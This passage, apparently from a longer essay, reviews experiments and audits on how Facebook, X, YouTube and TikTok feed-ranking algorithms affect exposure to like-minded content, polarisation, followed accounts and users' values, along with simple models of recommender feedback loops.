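Researchers can test the effects of ranking more directly with experiments, because they can change the feed while leaving people's friends, Pages and Groups the same. Nyhan and colleagues first measured ordinary feeds in the summer of 2020. The median American user got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other political side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most of what people saw was not about politics or the news.

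The researchers then ran an experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 adults who had agreed to take part. Facebook demoted all posts from like-minded friends, Pages and Groups, including those about holidays and pets, in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. On a typical day, these participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 for the others. Posts from the other side filled less than half of the gap, because many of the participants' remaining connections were politically neutral.

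Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave another random group of volunteers a chronological feed for the same three months. Some of the volunteers used Facebook and others Instagram. The same team also ran a Facebook experiment that hid all reshared posts. The effects on Facebook feeds are easier to understand side by side:

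| Feed | From like-minded sources | From the other side | Like-minded posts for each opposing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 1.3 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 2.6 |

Switching off the ranking reduced the shares of like-minded and opposing posts by almost the same proportion. The usual ranking had apparently promoted sources with a clear political leaning, on either side, over moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. The balance between the two sides depended mainly on people's existing connections, so it changed little except under an algorithm designed to demote one side.

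Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from like-minded sources as strongly as they could without leaving some people with almost empty feeds, but more than a third of posts still came from those sources. Facebook's feed in 2020 drew mostly on accounts that people had chosen to connect with, which limited how far the ranking could move them toward or away from like-minded sources. TikTok can fill Owen's feed with posts from the whole platform, so his existing connections don't protect or confine him in the same way.

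The chronological feed had other effects. Participants in the ranked group spent 73% more time on Facebook and Instagram than the average user, while those with a chronological feed spent only 37% more. On Facebook, the chronological group saw 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked group, but 43% less uncivil content. Some also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, partly replacing one ranked feed with another.

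Despite these changes, none of the three experiments found a significant effect on polarisation. People who saw fewer like-minded posts disliked the other party about as much as people with ordinary feeds, and their views were about as extreme. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their eight main measures. If people's ratings of the opposing party on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of that size would be 3 points. Any average effect over the three months must therefore have been small.

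A small effect over three months could matter if it accumulated for ten years, or if new users were more impressionable. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but all the participants were existing users. For ethical reasons, the researchers also chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. Hearing a message a third less often might not change someone who has heard it for years, even if the message originally changed them a great deal.

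Switching participants to a chronological feed also couldn't remove all of the algorithm's influence. Their friends still used ranked feeds, so the posts those friends shared had often reached them through the algorithm, and ranking may already have influenced what people wrote. Ranking may also have lasting effects on users' habits, as researchers suspected in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026).

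### Facebook's emergency changes

The participants with ordinary feeds did not see Facebook's usual ranking, because Facebook made 63 temporary changes to it around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Facebook called these changes "break-glass" measures. Slashdot's *Facebook Removes Temporary Algorithm Change That Had Blocked Misinformation* quotes news reports that one emergency change made large publishers such as CNN and National Public Radio more visible and made hyperpartisan Pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Guess and colleagues did not mention the measures in their article.

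Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this result could mislead readers about how the normal algorithm behaves. The paper found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from election day until early March, a period that overlapped with the experiment. Facebook's emergency measures probably explain much of that drop.

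The ranked feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures removed 24% of such posts from the ranked feed, it would have had about 78 without them, or 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer. This estimate is rough because the drop covers only about the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Election misinformation may also have surged, in which case the measures were more effective than the 24% suggests.

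In a published reply, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, according to Australia's ADM+S Centre. Their original article had also warned that a different ranking system might produce different results. *Science*, which had published the article, added an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have affected the study's conclusions, as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports.

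The criticism is a serious problem for claims that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation or has no effect on polarisation, because a calmer, more mainstream feed than usual may also be less polarising. The criticism does less damage to the finding that ranking barely changed the balance between like-minded and opposing sources. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, the like-minded share of the ordinary feed stayed at about 53.7% throughout, with no sudden fall after the election. However, news was such a small part of people's feeds that a large change in which news they saw might not have shown up in the overall share.

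Bagchi and colleagues also complain more broadly that Facebook didn't have to tell anyone when it changed its ranking, while the academics had to publish their plans before they saw any data. The public still doesn't know the exact timing or effect of most of the 63 measures. A company that knew it was being studied could, in principle, improve its algorithm for a few months and then change it back.

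### Quick reactions and slower choices

Feeds can separate people by more than political leaning. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied race and religion, and asked whether algorithms sort people more when trained on hasty behaviour. Psychologists have found that people tend to show more prejudice in snap decisions than in careful ones. If so, an algorithm trained on snap decisions should favour a user's own group more than the user would on reflection.

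The researchers express this in a simple model. Let *u* be how much a user would value a post, and *b* the strength of the user's bias against people from another group. The chance that the user engages with a post by someone from that group is

1/(1 + e^(−*u*(1 − *b*)))

and for posts by people from the user's own group, *b* is zero. Suppose, with invented values, that a user would value two friends' posts equally, at *u* = 2. The chance of engaging with the post from the friend in the user's own group is 88%. If *b* is 0.1 when the user takes time to decide, the chance for the other friend's post is 86%. If *b* is 0.5 when the user is scrolling quickly, it falls to 73%. An algorithm that ranks posts by the quick clicks will put the second friend well below the first, though the user wanted to hear from both equally.

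Ranking can also spread the bias, because it scores a new post by how users responded to similar ones. A post that nobody would have treated unfairly can rank low because users scrolled past other posts by people from the same group.

Agan and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory by asking people to choose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on unhurried choices.

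The researchers then compared two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed, as Facebook called its main feed, learns largely from how people react while scrolling. People You May Know, which suggests new friends, learns from decisions that users said they made more deliberately. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each post or befriend each person, and the researchers checked whether Facebook's order matched the ratings.

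In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' ratings justified. On average, posts from same-race friends that were in the bottom quarter for appeal ranked nearly as high as other friends' posts in the next quarter up. The researchers detected no racial bias in People You May Know. They found the same pattern in India, where News Feed demoted Muslim friends' posts for Hindu users and Hindu friends' posts for Muslim users.

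This gives some support to the argument from impulse. Users had already accepted all these people as friends, but a system trained on the users' quick reactions made some of those friends less visible. A white user who had deliberately made friends with Black colleagues would hear less from them than she wanted, and might assume they had little to say.

The laboratory experiment is better evidence about the cause than the comparison on Facebook, because the two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways besides how quickly people respond to them. Participants may also have exaggerated their interest in friends from other groups to seem fair-minded. Agan and colleagues reply that people didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same exaggeration should have made the friend suggestions look biased too.

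Even an unbiased list of suggested friends can sort people. The study tested whether the list differed from what users said they wanted, so if a user mainly wanted friends of their own race, a list full of such people would have counted as unbiased.

### Groups that Facebook suggested

Facebook's group recommendations also make it hard to tell which groups people chose. Someone who joins a recommended group can argue with the other members, as Marta does on her forum, but didn't go looking for them.

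Horwitz and Seetharaman, in the *Wall Street Journal*, describe a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, who had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small number of hyperactive members had disproportionate influence. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly the Groups You Should Join and Discover features.

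If that figure counts everyone who joined after clicking on a suggestion, it includes some people who would have found the group anyway. Suppose 64 of every 100 new members came through a suggestion, and half of those would otherwise have heard about the group from a friend or searched for it. The tools would then have caused 32 of the 100 to join, which is still a lot. It would also help to know what share of people joined ordinary groups through suggestions. If that was 64% too, the tools weren't especially good at recruiting people to extremist groups. The percentage comes from one internal presentation about Germany, though Horwitz and Seetharaman report that other employees thought the problem wasn't limited to that country.

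A Facebook team called Common Ground proposed recommending a wider range of groups than people would normally come across. It also suggested that if two members of a parenting group began fighting about vaccinations, the moderators could set up a temporary subgroup for the argument. The team warned that some of its proposals might reduce engagement and called them "antigrowth". The team later disbanded. In response to the article, a spokeswoman said that Facebook had learned a lot since 2016 and was "not the same company today".

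After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook cancelled plans to resume recommending civic and health groups, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Election Law Blog quotes. People who had already joined such groups on Facebook's recommendation would have remained members of any that still existed, and posts from those groups could still appear in their feeds.

The main election study, by González-Bailón and colleagues, compared what a user's connections posted with what the feed showed, so it counted posts from suggested groups as part of what was already available to the user. The researchers acknowledge that algorithms had helped shape what was available. Their data show that most segregation was present before ranking, but some of it may have resulted from earlier recommendations of friends, Pages and Groups.

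Marta also found her forum through a recommendation, but it came from a friend who knew both her and the forum. That friend would have had to answer to her if the forum had turned out to be full of conspiracy theorists. Facebook's tools suggested groups to millions of people at once, and those who joined had no particular person to hold responsible.

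## X with its ranking switched on and off

The Facebook experiments removed ranking for people who had used it for years, so they couldn't show what happens when ranking begins. Researchers could test both adding and removing ranking on X, because its users in 2023 could choose between a chronological feed (Following) and a ranked one (For You). The ranked feed reorders posts from followed accounts, hides some of them and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use one feed or the other for about seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation, so the company had no say in the design.

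### Switching in both directions

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. When they joined the study, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and returning for a second survey, and 4,965 returned. The experiment ran from July to September 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought X and about a year before he endorsed Trump for president.

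This design amounts to two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed shows the effect of turning ranking on. Among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, the same comparison shows the effect of turning it off.

| Outcome (%) | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of switching on, in points (95% interval) | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
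|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 80.5 | 78.9 |

The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. People who found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable described them, for example, as contrary to the rule of law or as an attempt to stop his campaign. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching ranking on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21. That change is small, but it happened over only seven weeks.

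Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, even though the second experiment had three times as many participants as the first. The combined index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, and the published P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If turning ranking off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the index would have moved by about −0.12, well outside that interval.

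Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party), though people did change their minds about Zelensky. This counts against the idea that a ranked feed drives two camps apart as much as the Facebook results do.

In the table, the people who switched to ranking ended up much like those who had used it all along, as one would expect if ranking shifts people once and the shift lasts. But the researchers didn't choose who started on which feed. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and university-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. The difference between switching ranking on and switching it off remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured. For example, people who seek out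 a setting to turn off ranking may care more about being in control, and may also react differently to unfamiliar posts.

### What ranking put in the feed

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their two feeds, ranked and chronological. A language model then classified the posts by political leaning and type of account. Posts in the ranked feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. News organisations accounted for 11.3% of posts in the ranked feed, down from 26.7% in the chronological feed, while political activists accounted for 27.3%, up from 21.5%. The share of entertainment posts was also higher in the ranked feed.

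Conservative posts increased by 2.9 percentage points and liberal posts by 1.0, but liberal posts were still about twice as common in the ranked feed. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, said in an interview for T-invariant's *Social Networks* that the algorithm made feeds somewhat less left-wing rather than right-wing.

The conservative share of political posts was higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, at 9.3% versus 5.4% for Democrats and 54.2% versus 52.4% for Republicans and independents. The attitude changes, however, seem to have occurred almost entirely among Republicans and independents. The researchers caution that the sample was too small for a reliable comparison, but Zhuravskaya offers the explanation that people are easier to persuade when they already partly agree.

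Nobody outside the company can say whether X favoured conservative posts on purpose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tilt came from the owner's preferences or from a neutral search for engagement that happened to reward conservative posts. The tilt is also older than Musk's ownership. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an earlier experiment by Twitter and academics on about two million users found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. The tilt also isn't the same everywhere. The test accounts in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) were shown more from the far-right AfD than from any other party, but the feed also over-represented the BSW, a left-wing populist party. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's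 (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks that engagement ranking amplifies whatever political content is already prominent, so it could push opinion in another direction in another country.

### Follows that remain when ranking stops

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow while using the ranked feed. The feed shows them posts from conservative activists they had never heard of, and some people follow those activists. If they later switch to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, because that feed consists of posts from followed accounts.

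Owen could do the same on TikTok. If he followed the former teacher whose clips the app keeps showing him, her clips would still appear in his feed after TikTok stopped ranking it. As with a suggested group, passive sorting would have become active, and someone who studied only the list of accounts he follows would classify him as self-selected.

The researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased their following of conservative accounts by 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31) and of conservative activists by 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32). It did not significantly change their following of liberal accounts or news outlets, even though the ranked feed promoted liberal activists by about as many percentage points as conservative ones. Zhuravskaya takes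 this difference as an indirect sign that conservative posts were more engaging. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one did not significantly change the types of account they followed.

The unadjusted figure for conservative accounts was 8.0% with ranking off and 11.7% with it on, a difference of 3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0). The article describes this as the chance of following any conservative account. But one of its charts labels the measure a share, and the margin of error, about three points either way, fits a share better. A yes-or-no measure with so few people would have a margin of about five points.

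The small sample is the weakest part of this evidence. Of the people who shared their usernames, only 556 had started on the chronological feed, and 270 of them then switched. The researchers collected the follow lists only after the experiment, so they compared the two groups at the end and didn't track which accounts each person added. People also chose whether to share their usernames, and those who did may not be typical.

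A further test supports the explanation. The browser extension saved each person's chronological feed even while they used the ranked one, showing what they would see if they switched back. After seven weeks of ranking, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment. This group was even smaller, however. If the 599 people who ran the extension at the end had the same mix of starting feeds as the whole sample, only about 145 of them began on the chronological feed.

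Together these results make it likely that ranking changed whom people followed. They are weaker evidence that the new follows kept people's opinions from changing back. Nobody in the experiment switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one and back, yet Nature Asia (2026) summarised the study as showing that effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". The people who lost ranking had used it before the experiment, often for years, and the researchers inferred that their earlier follows were sustaining their views. But opinions may simply last once they have changed, whatever appears in the feed afterwards. Philine Widmer, another of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team hadn't expected the effects to be so one-directional, which suggests that they came up with at least part of the explanation after seeing the result.

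Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving chronological users seven weeks of ranking, returning them all to the chronological feed, and asking half of them to mute every account they had followed during those weeks. If only that half drifted back towards their old opinions, the newly followed accounts were sustaining the change. If neither half did, the new opinions no longer depended on those accounts.

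The mechanism matters for other research even if it explains only part of the asymmetry. Studies often treat a chronological feed as what people would see if they chose for themselves. On X, the chronological feed already contains some of the algorithm's past suggestions, so comparing it with the ranked feed understates how much ranking has shaped what people see. Gauthier and colleagues think this could also help explain why switching off ranking changed no attitudes on Facebook. That is plausible but less compelling than for X, since many people on Facebook are connected to relatives and classmates they did not need an algorithm to find.

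### Whether the ranking favours the like-minded

In the experiment, ranking didn't consistently sort users by likeness. Democrats saw a larger share of conservative posts when ranking was on, which made their feeds more mixed in that respect. But ranking also favoured activists from a user's own party, for both Democrats and other users.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, with 1,120 accounts on X run by a language model, GPT-4o. The model was instructed to play 14 invented characters, defined by traits such as age, education and political type, with 80 accounts for each. From 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the American presidential election, the accounts browsed both of X's feeds every day. For each post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies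 or ignore it.

The researchers fixed each account's politics in advance, which gives the study an advantage over one of real people. A real user's politics may partly result from years of using the feed, so it is hard to say whether the feed is responding to those politics or shaping them.

| Type of post | Share of the Following feed | Change in the For You feed, left-leaning accounts | Change in the For You feed, right-leaning accounts |
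|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The changes are relative, so across all accounts, right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% of the feed to about 18.4%. Ranking boosted these posts by nearly the same proportion for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which looks more like a general tilt than an attempt to show people what they agree with. For right-leaning accounts, the tilt happened to match their politics, and ranking also removed some left-leaning posts. Morosini and colleagues call the result an asymmetric echo chamber. Left-leaning accounts got more opposing posts and many more toxic ones.

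The agents' chronological feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, whereas liberal posts had outnumbered conservative ones among real users in 2023. The timing and definitions differed, but the agents had also picked the accounts they followed from X's page of suggestions. X's recommendations therefore shaped their unranked feeds from the first day, as they may shape a real user's over several years.

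The agents also acted far more often than real users do, because their instructions encouraged them to take at least one action for every five posts. Their accounts were new, and the study ran in the weeks after an election, which aren't typical. The comparison between the two feeds is still sound for those accounts. As in the experiment on real users, ranking boosted right-leaning posts for both sides.

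The audit also varied the age, gender or location an account displayed, without changing how it behaved. On average, this made little difference to the ranking's effect. It sometimes made a larger difference for particular characters, but in opposite directions, so the ranking may treat some groups differently even though the average difference is small.

### Posts at odds with users' values

People who share a party can still care about different things. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared feeds with users' personal values. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American X users about 19 values from a standard psychological list, including tradition, caring and concern for nature. A language model judged which of these values each post expressed. The researchers then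 checked which posts from followed accounts the ranking was more likely to promote into the For You feed.

For each user, they put the 19 values in order of personal importance, and compared this with the order in which the posts, or the ranking, favoured them. If *d* is the number of places by which a value differs between the two lists, and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*²/1140

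The correlation equals 1 if the lists match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation between users' values and the posts from the accounts they followed was 0.302 (95% interval 0.284 to 0.320). The average correlation between users' values and what the ranking promoted was −0.150 (−0.169 to −0.132). People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, but the ranking tended to promote the posts that matched them less.

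The misalignment is real but modest. If the lists were unrelated, a value would typically be 7.7 places from its position in the user's own list. A correlation of −0.150 corresponds to 8.3 places, and the correlation of 0.302 for followed accounts to 6.5 places.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Same measure in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
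| Posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues attribute the misalignment to replies. People like and repost what they agree with, but often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. With those weights, a post with a 1% chance of getting an angry reply from a user can outrank one with a 25% chance of getting a like. If Democrats argue more with posts they object to, the system will show them more of those posts.

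Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates this when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of the engagement in the study was with posts that matched users' values, and only 6.8% of it was replies. The evidence about replies is also thin, because the researchers had only 961 labelled engagements from 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to those, about 65 were replies. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the explanation causally, and Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the difference between the parties might instead arise because X has more right-wing content.

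The audit by AI agents also shows that a user's own arguments can't be the whole cause. The agents could read replies but not write them, and the left-leaning ones still got 80% more toxic posts from the ranked feed. The system might have predicted their behaviour from that of real left-leaning users who do argue, or treated opening the replies as a sign of interest.

The same tilt in every user's feed could also produce much of the misalignment. The ranking promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and universal concern. The correlations appear to rely on one promotion score for each value, estimated across all users. If so, a feed that treated everyone alike would appear misaligned with the values of anyone who ranks caring above tradition, and the average misalignment would be greater for Democrats if more of them rank the two that way.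 The study shows that the posts X promoted were a poor match for its users' values, but it doesn't show that the ranking was based on what each person would object to.

### What users said they wanted

In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025) collected the first ten posts in each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. Each user then rated both sets of posts in a random order, without being told which feed a post came from.

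The ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Ranking increased the anger expressed in political posts by 0.75 standard deviations. After reading ranked posts, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Gauthier and colleagues found no such change in affective polarisation later that year, after seven weeks on the ranked feed. These feelings may fade soon after people read the posts, although they could still build up over a longer period.

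Users rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, but they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political posts. The ranking had selected political posts that people would respond to but would have preferred not to see. This supports the argument that a feed that learns from people's impulses serves them badly, at least on politics.

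Milli and colleagues then ran an approximate test of whether impulse also changes whom people hear from. They re-ranked each user's twenty or so posts by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. On reflection, people wanted a more like-minded feed than the algorithm gave them.

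This is the opposite of what Agan and colleagues found for race on Facebook, where quick reactions favoured a user's own group more than considered choices did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. The short list of posts may also have mattered, because half of it came from an algorithm that favoured angry posts, so users had few civil posts from opponents to choose. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

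Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that feeds built from users' chosen values differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Epstein raised the same concern about these feeds, telling 404 Media that they could become "value echo chambers".

### How X has changed its ranking

X no longer uses the ranking these researchers studied. In July 2026 it began giving more prominence to posts from mutual followers, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the algorithm hadn't previously considered these ties, so friends' replies were hard to find and the reply section felt like a battlefield full of strangers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *X平台官宣调整推荐算法* (2026) that Bier also expected the change to help people gather around shared interests.

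After the study of values came out in August, Bier, who had by then left the job, largely confirmed its authors' suspicion. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Bier wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that multiplying the weight of those predictions by 15 for friends' posts had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. X hasn't published the measurements behind that figure. The company may have gone further by December. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the public code, Mick reports that posts written to attract replies may no longer earn points for them, though the code doesn't confirm that this rule is in force.

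These changes should make X less quarrelsome, but they may also sort people more by likeness. The accounts people follow match their values more closely than the posts the old ranking promoted, and a mutual follow requires two people to choose each other. Democrats, for example, will probably see fewer posts from strangers who anger them, but also fewer posts from Republicans.

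## YouTube and TikTok

On Facebook and X, the accounts people had chosen to follow limited how much ranking could change their feeds. TikTok can build a feed without such choices, as it does for Owen. YouTube falls somewhere in between, since its viewers can subscribe to channels and usually pick the next video themselves from a list of suggestions. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, describe TikTok viewers' control as "indirect" because viewers influence the next video only by how they respond to earlier ones.

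### How quickly the feed adapts

TikTok doesn't publish exactly how much weight it gives each signal, so researchers create automated accounts with fixed habits and record what appears in their feeds. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 such accounts in the summer of 2024, each programmed to favor videos about video games, food or both. A language model classified each video by its description and hashtags. If the video matched the account's assigned interests, the account liked it, watched it again up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, it moved on after 5% to 10% of the video.

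On average, TikTok began showing more of what an account liked after 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Most accounts reached this point within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. By the end, gaming had filled 67% of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food 52% of the food accounts' feeds. Accounts whose feeds matched their interests most closely saw the fewest new hashtags.

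Owen would probably have to watch for longer, since he doesn't like or follow anything and TikTok has far fewer clips about home education than about video games. Early in 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tested which signals affect the feed most (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They ran pairs of accounts that behaved alike except that one watched some videos for longer, liked some, or followed some of the creators. Longer viewing made a pair's feeds diverge most, whereas earlier audits had found that following had the largest effect.

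This fits Owen's story, but the evidence is weak. Longer viewing reduced the similarity between paired feeds by only about 2% or less. When the researchers asked TikTok for the accounts' data, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the accounts had used the website rather than the app, so the ranking system may never have received those signals. Chance also strongly affects these feeds. Two accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag similarity of only 10%, compared with 35% in an audit a few years earlier.

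### How a small preference can fill a feed

Suppose a viewer finishes 55% of the videos she sees on topic A and 45% of those on topic B (these figures are invented). Two systems both measure these rates correctly. The first shows topics in proportion to the rates, so her feed is 55% A and 45% B. The second always shows videos on the topic she is more likely to finish, so it shows her only A. On average, she would finish 50.5 of every 100 videos in the first feed and 55 in the second, so a company that cared only about finished videos would drop topic B to gain 4.5 more per 100.

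The second system would never detect a change if she came to prefer B. Real systems therefore explore, by showing people some videos that they aren't predicted to like best. If the second system fills a fifth of the feed with topics picked at random, the feed becomes 90% A and 10% B.

So far her tastes have stayed the same. Now suppose people come to like what they see more of. Each week, her finishing rate for A moves a tenth of the way towards A's share of the feed, and the two rates still add up to 100%.

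| System | A's share of the feed at the start | Finishing rate for A after ten weeks | Finishing rate for A in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Always the likelier topic | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Likelier topic, with a fifth of the feed random | 90% | 78% | 90% |

The proportional feed doesn't change her tastes, but the other two turn a slight preference for A into a strong one. Someone who saw only her later behaviour might conclude that she had always strongly preferred A.

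But exposure could also bore her. If weeks of A reduced her finishing rate for it to 44% while B stayed at 45%, the system that explores would switch to B, while the system that doesn't would keep showing her A. Whether a feedback loop narrows someone's tastes therefore depends on how they respond to repetition as well as on the algorithm.

TikTok seems to fall between the proportional system and the extreme one. The accounts that liked both gaming and food treated the two topics the same, but Baumann and colleagues estimate that their feeds settled at 49% gaming, 18% food and 33% neither. Excluding the unrelated videos, the split was 73% to 27%. Gaming also did better among accounts with a single interest, but the rates for those accounts would have produced a split of about 56% to 44% in the mixed feeds. TikTok may have favoured the topic that was already ahead. Gaming videos may also have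 been easier to recognise, or there may have been more of them to show.

The unrelated third of the feed is also hard to interpret, because some of it was probably exploration and some may have been bad guesses.

### What simulations assume about users

*When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, by Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), uses a formula that covers the whole range from random recommendations to always showing the favourite. The chance of recommending an item is

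e^(*α* × its score) / Σ e^(*α* × each item's score)

where the score measures how well an item fits the user's tastes, and the sum covers all the items. If there are just two items, one on each topic, and the invented finishing rates serve as scores, an *α* of 0 ignores the viewer's tastes and gives a 50/50 feed. An *α* of 2 gives 55/45, 10 gives 73/27, and 50 gives 99/1. A designer who turned up *α* to make recommendations more accurate could therefore turn a mild preference into an almost uniform feed.

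The simulated users also have confirmation bias, meaning that they favour what already suits them. If *x* is an item's score, from −1 to 1, and *β* is the strength of the bias, the chance of a positive response is

(1 + *x*)^*β* / [(1 + *x*)^*β* + (1 − *x*)^*β*]

For an item that suits the user slightly (*x* = 0.1), the chance of a positive response is 55% when *β* is 1 and 65% when *β* is 3. A positive response moves the user's tastes towards the item, and a negative one moves them away.

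Tang and colleagues prove that the variety of recommendations in their model falls over time, at least when users are uninfluenced by friends and have no general habit of praising or criticising things. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that users' responses, on average, strengthen their existing likes and dislikes, and that nobody tires of a favourite topic. The researchers took some users' starting tastes from ratings on two product-review sites, but the model generated the later changes, so the result doesn't show whether real viewers would get bored.

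*Segregation Before Polarization*, by Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), adds a social network. Each of 500 simulated people holds an opinion between −1 and 1, follows about 15 others and receives ten recommended posts at a time. Their opinions move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own view, and they ignore the rest. Sometimes they stop following someone they disagree with and instead follow the author of a recommended post they agree with.

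The researchers compared a system that recommends posts with similar opinions to one that recommends people with many shared connections. When people changed their opinions and their connections at comparable rates, recommending similar opinions tended to separate the network into like-minded groups before the groups' opinions had moved far apart. Networks that separated this way still nearly always reached a consensus if nobody reposted, but with reposting many split into lasting camps.

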